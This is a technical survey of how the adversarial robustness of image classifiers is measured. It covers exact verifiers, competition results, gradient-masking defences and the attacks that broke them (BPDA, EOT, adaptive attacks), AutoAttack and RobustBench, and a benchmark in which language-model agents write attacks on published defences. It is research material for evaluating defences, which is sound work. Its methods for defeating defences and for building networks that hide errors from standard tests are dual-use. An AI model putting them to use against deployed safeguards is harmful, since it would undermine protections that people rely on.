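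An attack gives an upper limit on worst-case accuracy and a verifier gives a lower limit, the reverse of their roles for worst-case loss. The lower limit is the certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which a verifier has found a certificate.

### A network as a mixed-integer program

Tjeng and colleagues obtain exact answers by rewriting the network as a mixed-integer linear program. This is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and commercial solvers for such programs have existed for decades. Weighted sums and convolutions are already linear, and so are the limits of an l-infinity ball. Only the ReLUs need translating. If a ReLU's input x lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, Tjeng and colleagues add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and impose four constraints:

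**y ≤ x − l(1 − a),  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≥ 0**

For the unit in the tiny classifier, l is −1 and u is 2. The variable a then selects one of the ReLU's two behaviours:

| Constraint | With a = 0 | With a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| y ≤ x + (1 − a) | y ≤ x + 1 | y ≤ x |
| y ≥ x | y ≥ x | y ≥ x |
| y ≤ 2a | y ≤ 0 | y ≤ 2 |
| y ≥ 0 | y ≥ 0 | y ≥ 0 |
| Together | y = 0, and x is between −1 and 0 | y = x, and x is between 0 and 2 |

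The program's last condition is that some wrong label scores higher than the true one. The program then has a solution if and only if the ball contains a misclassified input, and that solution is an adversarial example.

Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 makes the program much easier to solve, but it also allows values of y that the real unit never produces. At x = 0.5, the real unit outputs 0.5, while the loosened constraints allow anything from 0.5 to 1. The allowed points form a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). The loosened program still gives the exact lowest score of 1 here, because that score lies at a corner and the real unit reaches all three corners. In a network with many ReLUs, the slack in one layer carries into the next, and the bound gets further from the true lowest score.

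### Why exact answers are expensive

A ReLU whose input can be either negative or positive within the ball has two cases, so each such unit doubles the number of combinations. Ten units give 1,024 combinations, and 300 give about 2 × 10^90. A clever solver skips most of them, but probably no method can do so for every network. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in their 2017 paper introducing the Reluplex verifier that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) gives this as the reason certificates need so much more computation than attacks.

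"NP-complete" means here that anyone can check a proposed adversarial example quickly, by running the network on it, and that every other problem whose solutions are quick to check can be translated into a question about a ReLU network. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve all those problems quickly too. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

A set of test networks in VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, shows how the translation works. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain the encoding in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each network encodes a logic puzzle, in which the solver must make each variable true or false so that every statement in a list holds. Each input stands for one variable and ranges from 0 to 1. Part of the network computes whether the statements hold, and the rest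 rules out inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. The second part needs only one ReLU per variable, since x − max(2x − 1, 0) is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Some input in the box produces a forbidden output exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

This proof concerns the hardest possible networks, and trained networks are often much easier. Tjeng and colleagues found that most ReLUs are stable: their input keeps the same sign throughout the ball, so they need no 0-or-1 variable. One of their MNIST networks had 48,064 ReLUs, but only 312 were unstable on average. Solving time depends far more on the number of unstable ReLUs than on the total. Of two networks with 4,804 ReLUs each, one had 121 unstable ReLUs and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the other had 546 and took 136 seconds. The slower network came from adversarial training, and the faster one from a method that minimises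 an upper bound on the loss.

### Finding an error is not maximising the loss

Solvers usually look for the true label's smallest lead over its best rival across the allowed inputs, rather than the highest cross-entropy loss. This lead is the margin loss with its sign reversed. Often solvers only determine whether the smallest lead is above zero. Cross-entropy depends on all the scores at once, through exponentials that a linear program cannot express directly.

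The smallest lead does confine the highest cross-entropy to a range. If the smallest lead is m and there are k labels, then:

**log(1 + e^(−m)) ≤ highest cross-entropy ≤ log(1 + (k − 1)·e^(−m))**

The lower limit applies when only one wrong label comes close to the true one, and the upper limit when all of them do at the same point. With ten labels and a smallest lead of 1, the highest loss is between 0.31 and 1.46. An "exact" result in this literature is therefore an exact count of the inputs that have an error nearby, or the exact distance to the nearest error, and rarely identifies the most-adversarial example itself.

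### Attacks compared with exact answers

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues measured how much larger an attack's perturbations were than the smallest possible ones. They trained an MNIST network with only 72 hidden units, chose ten images, and ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on each for all nine wrong labels. They then used Reluplex to search for a closer example with the same wrong label, repeatedly halving the range of possible minimum distances until it was narrower than 0.001.

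Measured in l-infinity, the attack's changes averaged 0.042 and the smallest possible changes averaged 0.038, with an average reduction per case of about 12%. On an adversarially trained copy of the network, the averages were 0.211 and 0.193, and the average reduction per case was again about 12%. But these averages cover only the searches that finished, which were 38 of 90 on the ordinary network and 81 of 90 on the adversarially trained one. The unfinished searches may well be the cases where the attack did worst.

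The attack also missed by much more than the average in many cases, with the true minimum 30% or 40% below the attack's result. For an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the gap ranged from 21% to 47% across the wrong labels. The gradient at the original image had led the attack away from the nearest error and into a worse local minimum. Starting with a small step in the right direction fixed this, but random first steps did not help much.

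Tjeng and colleagues counted errors inside a fixed ball instead. For one MNIST network at ε = 0.1, they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and a certificate for all the rest. This was the first exact adversarial accuracy for an MNIST classifier at that ε, and it took about ten hours on eight processors. PGD had found errors for 4.11% of the images, so it missed 27 of the 438. They repeated the comparison on three more networks of the same design, each trained for a larger ε:

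| ε | Wrong with no change | PGD found an error | An error exists | Share of vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The last column counts only images that the network classifies correctly before any change, since the others need no attack. By that measure, PGD does worse even in the best row than the headline figures of 4.11% and 4.38% suggest. In the worst row, it failed on more than four in ten of the images it should have made the network misclassify.

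PGD nearly always succeeded when the closest error was near the original image, but its success rate fell sharply as the minimal perturbation approached ε. Tjeng and colleagues attribute this drop to the starting points, since fewer random starts lead to an error when the errors lie near the edge of the ball. Their analysis used a single random start per image, so restarts would have found some of the errors that PGD missed. They also point out that someone could deliberately train a network to have its errors just inside the edge of the ball, where PGD would be likely to miss them.

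### How modern verifiers work

Verifiers have since become much faster. The leading one, α,β-CROWN, combines quick approximate bounds with a method called branch and bound:

1. Compute a lower bound on the true label's lead over the whole ball. If it is above zero, the model makes no error and the search ends.
2. Otherwise, choose an unstable ReLU and split the problem in two, with the ReLU's input negative in one part and positive in the other.
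3. Bound the lead again in each part, and discard every part where the bound is above zero.
4. Keep splitting until no parts are left, an error turns up, or the time runs out.

For the tiny classifier, interval propagation gave a lower bound of only −2 on the score, and splitting removes that slack. When x is negative, y is zero and the score is 3 + x, which is at least 2. Otherwise, y equals x and the score is 3 − x, which is at least 1. The score is therefore always positive, which proves that the classifier makes no error.

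α,β-CROWN needs fewer splits because its bounds are lines instead of ranges. For the same unit, y never rises above the line from (−1, 0) to (2, 2), so the score is at least 5/3 − x/3. This is never below 1 in the ball, so the line proves the point with no split at all. Below the unit, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid, and the α in the name stands for these slopes, which the program tunes by gradient ascent to tighten the bound. The β part carries the conditions from each split into the calculation. All of this runs on graphics processors, which can bound many parts at once.

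### What verifiers can now handle

Ladner and colleagues ran thirteen tools on 3,373 problems in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams the year before. α,β-CROWN won in 2026 by solving 3,164 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, followed closely with 3,108.

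The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems on it, some of which allowed changes to only a single pixel. On two CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, it settled 160 of 200. Transformers are harder. The two vision transformers had at most 76,000 parameters and were tested at an ε of only 1/255, but α,β-CROWN still left 77 of 200 problems open. Whether a verifier can settle a problem depends at least as much on the size of the ball, the type of network and its training as on the number of parameters.

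A certificate can also be wrong if the program that issues it is faulty. The organisers counted 94 results from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect. On the transformers, ACT reported certificates for all 200 problems, far more than any other tool. That could be a real advance, but the test's designers warn that it may not expose a faulty verifier, because they had removed nearly all inputs with known errors.

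One entrant, SuperSimple, consisted of a plain PGD search followed by a quick approximate bound. Its results allow a fresh comparison between PGD and the best verifier on each set of problems:

| Problems | Errors found by the best verifier | Errors found by plain PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 networks | 33 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet network | 39 | 35 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 47 | 38 |
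| SoundnessBench | 45 | 0 |

PGD did nearly as well as the verifiers on ordinary image networks. But 40 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems remained unresolved, and they may contain errors that no method found. The collision-avoidance networks have just five inputs and 300 units, yet PGD missed a fifth of their known errors, so a small network is not necessarily easy to attack. SoundnessBench contains errors deliberately hidden from attacks like PGD, and PGD found none of them. Its networks use only standard layers, so a tester could not tell from the architecture that they contain hidden errors.

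### The gap on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the gap between attacked and certified accuracy depends almost entirely on the training method. Melis and colleagues compare two networks with the same seven-layer design. The first had ordinary adversarial training, and the second learned from the first with an added penalty on the upper bound from interval propagation, a form of certified training.

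| Training | Accuracy with no change | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Certified | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

For the second network, the true worst-case accuracy is known to within 0.85 percentage points, so AutoAttack can have missed errors on at most 85 of the 10,000 test images. Ladner and colleagues report a similar network on which α,β-CROWN certified 35.49% of images and ran out of time on 1.34%, which leaves a range of about the same width. For the adversarially trained network, the range runs from roughly 0% to 42%. The lower bound is an estimate from the first ten images, none of which α,β-CROWN could certify within 1,000 seconds each. It reflects the verifier's limits and is not evidence that the attack missed anything.

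Certified training provides this knowledge but lowers ordinary accuracy by nearly 20 points, and it is improving slowly. Plain interval training, which dates from 2018, reaches 35.28% certified accuracy when well tuned, about half a point below the newer method. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos conclude that progress at larger values of ε has stalled. The highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list is 40.39%, from a specialised network called SortNet. Its design guarantees that no score changes by more than the largest change to any pixel, so a prediction is certified if its score leads the others by more than 2ε on the original image. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes methods of this type as the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" at 8/255.

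More computing time is unlikely to close the gap soon. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos needed 1,311 hours to verify one group of CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced the total to 208 hours and did not change which networks were selected as best.

### From small networks to large ones

Carlini, Katz and colleagues proposed using small networks to test methods that people use on large ones. They argued that a defence that fails on a large dataset will probably fail on a small one too, where a verifier can expose the failure. Adversarial training passed this test, raising the average minimal perturbation about 4.2 times, from 0.039 to 0.165, across the 35 cases that Reluplex finished on both networks. No future attack can overturn that result for those cases. Carlini, Katz and colleagues also took the 12% figure as support for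 the conjecture by Mądry and colleagues that gradient attacks come close to the best possible.

The evidence supports a modest version of that conjecture. When ε is small and the gradients are informative, a strong attack's estimate of robust accuracy has usually been within one or two percentage points of the true value, in cases where the true value could be checked. It would be surprising if this failed completely in larger networks of the same kind. A failed attack on a single image is much weaker evidence of robustness, because attacks have fallen short by up to 47% in distance. The MNIST results also suggest that the estimates get worse as ε grows.

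The networks that can be checked exactly are also a biased sample. Verifiers finish on networks with few unstable ReLUs. Such a network is close to linear within the ball, and on a linear model a single gradient step finds the worst point. So gradient attacks probably work best on the same networks that have exact answers. A large adversarially trained network has many more unstable units, and nobody has an exact answer for one at 8/255. Its robust accuracy is trusted because many different attacks have failed to lower the figure much further, but SoundnessBench shows that a network can contain errors that a standard attack never finds.

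## What does a worst-case search show about a defence?

A single adversarial example refutes the claim that a model is right on every input in a ball. A search that finds no error is harder to interpret, because a strong defence and a weak attack give the same result. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes this as an asymmetry between attackers, who need only one method that works, and defenders, who must show that none can. A certificate would prove that the ball contains no errors, but most large networks lack one, so their designers can only report the attacks that failed. Such reports have a poor record, and later work has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

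### Obscurity

Uesato and colleagues give the problem a formal definition. Let L be the true adversarial risk, and let L̂(f) be the average loss at the points that an attack f finds. Then:

**obscurity to attack f = L − L̂(f)**

Obscurity is never negative, because no attack can find a loss above the true maximum. If the loss counts errors, obscurity is the gap between accuracy under the attack and true worst-case accuracy. A network with 75% accuracy under an attack and 5% at its true worst points has an obscurity of 70 percentage points to that attack.

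The true risk is usually unknown, but obscurity can be bounded from both sides. A stronger attack gives a lower limit. If it reduces the same network's accuracy to 10%, the obscurity to the earlier attack is at least 65 points. A verifier gives an upper limit, which is the gap between attacked and certified accuracy. For the CIFAR-10 network that Melis and colleagues trained with certified training, obscurity to AutoAttack is at most 0.85 points. For the adversarially trained network of the same design, the limit is about 42 points, which is too high to be informative.

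Ordinary test error scatters around the true value and gets closer to it as the test set grows. An attack's estimate of adversarial risk always errs on the low side, and collecting more test images does not correct this. A tester who runs a weak attack on a million images gets a precise estimate of the model's error under that attack, not of its adversarial risk.

Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether an attack would find adversarial examples if the model had any. The defence's design often gives a good clue. An operation without a gradient will stop a gradient attack, and an attack on a substitute model may miss the real model's weaknesses. The researchers used such reasoning to pick out defences with high obscurity, and stronger attacks then broke all of them. They call a model "transparent" if some efficient attack comes close to its true risk. Transparency also matters for training.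 If only gradient-free attacks work on a model, adversarial training becomes impractical because those attacks need orders of magnitude more computation.

### How a defence can mask its gradients

Many of the broken defences worked by gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues describe three mechanisms and a remedy for each.

A defence may contain an operation with no usable gradient. Suppose the two-input classifier with score 3a − 4b first rounds each input to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to either input almost never changes the score, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays at its starting point. But the classifier still gets the corner at (0.3, 0.4) wrong, because rounding leaves that point unchanged.

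The attacker can get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the model with the rounding but computes the gradient as if the rounding left its input unchanged. This restores the slopes of 3 and −4, and PGD reaches the same corner as before. In general, only when computing the gradient, the attacker replaces an operation that has no useful gradient with a smooth one that behaves similarly. Athalye and colleagues found that also using the replacement when running the model worked much worse or not at all.

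One defence of this type, thermometer encoding, turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, and 80% when they added adversarial training. BPDA lowered these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone gave 47%, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. The designers had trained it on examples from a weak attack, which did not prepare it for a stronger one.

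Randomness has a similar effect, because the gradient changes every time the model runs. Another defence resizes each image by a random amount and adds a random border before classifying it, so a perturbation that works at one size and position may fail at another. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) gets around this by averaging the gradients from many random draws at every step to increase the average loss. The defence's designers had measured 32.8% accuracy and dismissed an attack over many more random patterns as computationally impossible. EOT reduced the accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

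The third mechanism is a long computation in which the gradient vanishes or explodes. PixelDefend "purifies" each image before classification by repeatedly adjusting the pixels to make the image more likely according to a generative model. Backpropagating through this loop is like backpropagating through an extremely deep network. If each of 100 rounds halves the gradient, only about 10^−30 of it remains. The attacker can avoid the loop by a change of variables, called reparameterisation. They write the image as h(z), where h produces only images that the loop does not change, and then search over z.

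Designers build these three mechanisms into their defences, knowingly or not. A network can also learn to mask its gradients during training. Uesato and colleagues cite evidence that this happens in adversarial training with a one-step attack, unless the attack starts from a random point.

### Three rounds of broken defences

Uesato and colleagues tested five defences, first with attacks like those in the original papers and then with attacks suited to each defence's design. Three of the tests used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

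| Defence | Images and ε | Accuracy under the original type of attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack | Obscurity to the original attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | under 10% | over 65 points |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | 75 points |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | under 1% | over 35 points |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% | 15 points |
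| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | no lower figure found | unknown |

The guided denoiser is a network that cleans an image before it reaches a classifier. It had won a 2017 competition against more than 100 attacks whose designers did not know the defence. Its original "white-box" test computed adversarial examples for the classifier alone and then passed them through the denoiser. But the denoiser has ordinary gradients, so Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as one network, which reduced accuracy to zero. PixelDefend's loop does block PGD, so they attacked it with SPSA, a gradient-free method.

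PixelDefend's generative model can also be used as a detector that rejects unlikely images. In tests, it caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples while rejecting 1% of unaltered images. When the attacker searched for images that were both misclassified and likely, the detector caught none of them.

In the same year, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted for 2018. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely, reducing four to 0% accuracy, and partly broke the seventh, Defense-GAN, leaving it with 55% accuracy. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training, and their claims held.

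Athalye and colleagues urged designers to test every defence with an adaptive attack, meaning one built after the defence is final and with full knowledge of it. They compared this to evaluating a model on test data. If the designer later changes the defence, the attacker must be able to adapt the attack to the new version.

Most designers took the advice, but their tests still missed weaknesses. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. They then chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, nearly all of them tested this way, and got past every one using existing techniques. The original testers had used attacks that did not fit the defence, or had stopped too early.

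One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest tenth of the values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which values are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient is accurate only in a tiny region. The designers intended this to stop gradient attacks, and reported 50.0% accuracy for an adversarially trained network. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients at 20,000 random points around the current image before each step, and after 100 steps the accuracy was 0.16%.

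Other evaluations went wrong in ways that had little to do with gradients:

- One defence used a separate detector for each label. The designers' attack tried to fool all the detectors for wrong labels, although only the detector for the predicted label matters. Aiming at one label at a time lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.
- Another detector looked for inputs whose scores change unusually under random noise, and its designers claimed to catch 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues searched for altered images whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. With averaging over the noise, the detector caught none of them.
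- A randomised classifier sometimes misread even unaltered images, with a probability of 5% to 10%. An attacker could simply submit the same image until it failed.
- One team had left the sign operation out of its version of PGD. The clue was that the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy but over 32% with the margin loss, a much larger gap than usual.

Adversarial training has held up fairly well in these tests. Uesato and colleagues did not expect it to mask gradients, but checked by also attacking an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with SPSA. SPSA left 51% accuracy, compared with 47% under PGD, a gradient attack, and found errors that PGD had missed on only 0.2% of images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts adversarial training among the few defences that withstand adaptive attacks, but adds that it scales poorly to large models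 and does not carry over to other threat models.

### AutoAttack

Breaking defences by hand takes expertise, and even teams that followed published guidelines produced faulty evaluations. Croce and Hein wanted a test that works without adjustment to each defence. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
2. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn.
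3. FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the minimal perturbation, also for nine wrong labels.
4. Square Attack, a random search.

An image counts in a model's favour only if all four attacks fail on it. Different attacks often succeed on different images, so two attacks that each fool a model on 40% of images may together fool it on anywhere from 40% to 80%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. The robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for all but one model. The drop was over 10 points for 13 models and over 30 points for 8 of those. In the exception, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of that from a search that used 180 restarts and far more compute.

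The table shows five CIFAR-10 models. Alvin Chan and colleagues introduced one of the defences in 2020, and Tianyu Pang and colleagues introduced another that year.

| Defence | Reported accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
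| Adversarial training (Wong and colleagues) | 46.06% | 45.90% | 43.22% | 43.74% | 53.32% | 43.21% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.40% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Chan and colleagues | 15.50% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.40% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

The three gradient attacks agree closely on the two adversarially trained networks, but on the other models a single attack can fail badly. A tester who ran only Auto-PGD with cross-entropy on the last model in the table would have reported 89.48% accuracy when the true figure is zero. Auto-PGD with DLR was the most dependable of the four attacks, staying within 12 points of the best attack on every model.

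Croce and Hein also tested nine models with random components, averaging 20 gradients at each step. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than reported for all nine, and more than 10 points lower for seven. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

### RobustBench and its top result

AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets three conditions for entry, which roughly match the three mechanisms of gradient masking. A model must have gradients that are generally non-zero, give the same output every time for the same input, and run no optimisation loop when it classifies. Entrants must also publish a paper and share the trained network, so the organisers can run the test themselves. The organisers acknowledge that these rules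 may exclude sound ideas, but they prefer a reliable ranking to an open one.

Even for a permitted model, AutoAttack can overestimate accuracy under attack. The software therefore prints a warning if Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished. The organisers added this warning because of k-winners-take-all, a model whose accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when they ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one. Anyone may submit a better attack, and the ranking has a separate column for the lowest accuracy any attack has reached.

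*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the 98 models in the ranking for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Their average accuracy under AutoAttack is 53.44%. The highest is 75.28%, up from a record of 66.56% in early 2021, for a MeanSparse network that classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly. None of the 98 models is later than 2024, so progress on this test has slowed since then or work has moved elsewhere.

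The 75.28% figure is probably too high. MeanSparse takes an adversarially trained network and adds an operation that removes small variations of its inner values around their average. Where the operation flattens a value, the slope is zero, which is a mild form of the rounding problem. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, RobustBench lists a MeanSparse network with 44.78% accuracy under AutoAttack but 42.25% under Auto-PGD with BPDA. The same network without MeanSparse keeps 42.66%, so the whole improvement disappeared once the attack took the new operation into account.

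RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models by their lowest known accuracy under attack. In an April 2026 copy of the ranking, the third-placed model has 71.59%, and one MeanSparse entry is only seventh, behind a model with 69.71%. The top model's lowest known accuracy must therefore be between 71.59% and 75.28%.

### When the test becomes a target

MeanSparse illustrates a general objection to standard tests. If every paper reports accuracy under AutoAttack, researchers will favour designs that do well against AutoAttack, including designs that make it fail without being more robust. This can happen without bad faith, because someone who tries twenty variants and publishes the one with the highest score has partly selected for errors the test misses. Tramèr and colleagues state an informal theorem that, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. SoundnessBench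 is a working example, with networks built so that PGD misses their errors.

This objection can be partly answered. Training against a known attack, as adversarial training does, is acceptable if the resulting resistance extends to attacks that the designer did not use. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD lost only three points when AutoAttack replaced the original test. AutoAttack makes such resistance harder to fake by combining four different searches, and RobustBench excludes the easiest ways to disable them.

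The rest of the reply depends on people continuing to write new attacks. RobustBench publishes the results of adaptive attacks next to its own and, according to its package page, still invites more. The MeanSparse correction shows that this can work, but somebody had to notice the problem and correct it. Tramèr and colleagues would go further by making adaptive attacks the main evidence and putting standard attacks in an appendix as a basic check. AutoAttack covered four of the thirteen defences they studied, and it only partly broke two of those four, which they had broken completely. AutoAttack also cannot test a detector directly.

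*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) provides some evidence against the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Its tool breaks known attacks into reusable parts and searches for a combination that suits the defence under test. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the others it did about as well or better. Because such a tool chooses only among known ideas, it would still fail against a defence that takes a new idea to break.

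### Can AI agents break defences?

Agents based on language models might supply such ideas, and AutoAdvExBench tests whether they can also turn them into working attacks. An agent receives a paper about a defence, along with its code, and must write a program that produces adversarial images. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of real defences, drawn from 46 papers, and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. To collect the real defences, Carlini, Rando and colleagues narrowed 1,652 candidate papers to 211 suitable ones and kept those whose code they could run.

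Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, the version for the conference ICML, report these results:

| Agent | Course exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |

The two individual models are almost equal on the exercises, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many real defences. Research code is often untidy and poorly documented, a difficulty the exercises remove.

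The scores may overstate or understate what current agents can do. Some of the defences already had published attacks, which a model could have seen in training, although giving an agent the attack paper did not help it much. A success may also reflect a simplified implementation or poor settings, so it does not prove that the original defence is broken. But the best result on real defences rose from 21% in the March 2025 version to 37% in the conference version a few months later. Both sets of scores predate the models of 2026, and current agents can probably break more. When an agent fails to break a defence, the defence may be strong or the agent may have missed a weakness.

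### What makes a failed search informative?

A failed search is better evidence if the tester can show that the attack was working. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur with a good gradient attack:

| Warning sign | Why it suggests a faulty attack |
|---|---|
| One step finds more errors than many steps | More steps should find at least as many errors |
| An attack without gradients beats one with them | The second attacker has more information |
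| Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack missed | A good search should do better than chance |
| A much larger ε hardly lowers accuracy | The larger ball contains the smaller one |
| Accuracy stays above zero at any ε | A large enough ball contains images of other objects |

The last check is especially useful because the tester knows the right answer in advance. With ε = 0.5 and pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input will give that grey image one label, so it can be right only for images with that label. With ε = 1, or 255/255, the ball contains every possible image. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), one network for reading ballots still had 16% accuracy at that size under MIM, a many-step gradient attack. This result proves that the attack failed and is not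 evidence that the network is robust. The researchers then developed a better attack.

Running an attack with more steps and restarts shows whether the search has levelled off. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) doubled the steps of Auto-PGD to 200 and raised its restarts from one to ten. The defended network's accuracy levelled off as the steps increased, much as the undefended network's did, and fell almost to zero with a larger perturbation limit ε. The paper also found signs of gradient masking in two rival defences, where attacks that don't use gradients did better than AutoAttack's gradient attacks.

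Gradient-free attacks can also provide evidence for a defence. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared SPSA with PGD on a range of classifiers. SPSA was weaker on all but one type, so only that type showed signs of gradient masking. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), FAB and Square Attack found no errors that the two versions of Auto-PGD missed. Surviving an attack that reuses adversarial examples from another model is much weaker evidence, because even the best of these attacks usually succeed less than half the time, according to Tramèr and colleagues.

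Software can look for some of the warning signs. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that its automatic check caught 11 of 12 known cases of masking, a good result on a small sample. But passing the checks does not prove that the gradients are sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers have come to treat the five signs as a conclusive test. They studied defences that add random noise inside the network, and argue that these can seem robust because of masking even if they show none of the signs. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list might not cover every case.

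The remaining option is an adaptive attack, which requires a judgement about when to stop. Tramèr and colleagues had to make that judgement when they attacked the defence that used a detector for each label. Their attacks left 11% accuracy on one version and 37% on another, and they explained why they did not expect to get much lower. The defence was simple, with no obvious source of masking. Maximising a detector's score produced recognisable pictures of the object, as it does with other robust models. The attack was also simple, which left less room for mistakes, and doubling its steps to 200 and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. They still describe the result as empirical, because the defence has no certificate, and they invite readers to try to lower the accuracy further.

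## What does the worst point reveal about why a model fails?

An adversarial example whose original label is still correct proves that a model has a weakness, but it is much weaker evidence of the cause. The ball of allowed perturbations around an input can contain many separate maxima with nearly the same loss, so the pixel pattern a search finds depends partly on where the search started.

Even an exact worst point can be hard to interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues knew the worst point for their linear model of handwritten 3s and 7s, and they knew that the model's weights caused it. Yet they remark that a person would not readily see how the pattern of changes to the image relates to the two digits. Researchers who want to find causes therefore experiment on many high-loss points, changing the data, the network or the training and checking whether the same points still fool the model.

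### Pockets or straight lines

Szegedy and colleagues tried to explain how a network can do well on new images yet fail on inputs very close to nearly all of them. They suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" that are too improbable to turn up in a test set but so densely scattered that one lies near almost every image, much as there is a rational number near every real number. If so, the likely cause is that the network is so flexible that it behaves erratically where it has no data.

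Their own experiments don't fit this explanation well. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. The second network misclassified 5.9% of the adversarial examples made for the first, compared with 2.4% of images with random noise of similar size. With larger changes, the error rates were 43% and 2.7%. If the pockets were accidents of one network's training, a network trained on none of the same images should not share them.

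Goodfellow and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite cause, that models are too linear. If each input can change by at most ε (an l-infinity limit), the worst change moves a linear model's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and that sum grows with the number of inputs. With 3,072 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and an ε of 8/255, the score moves by 0.96, although each input contributes only about 0.0003. Deep networks are not linear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train.

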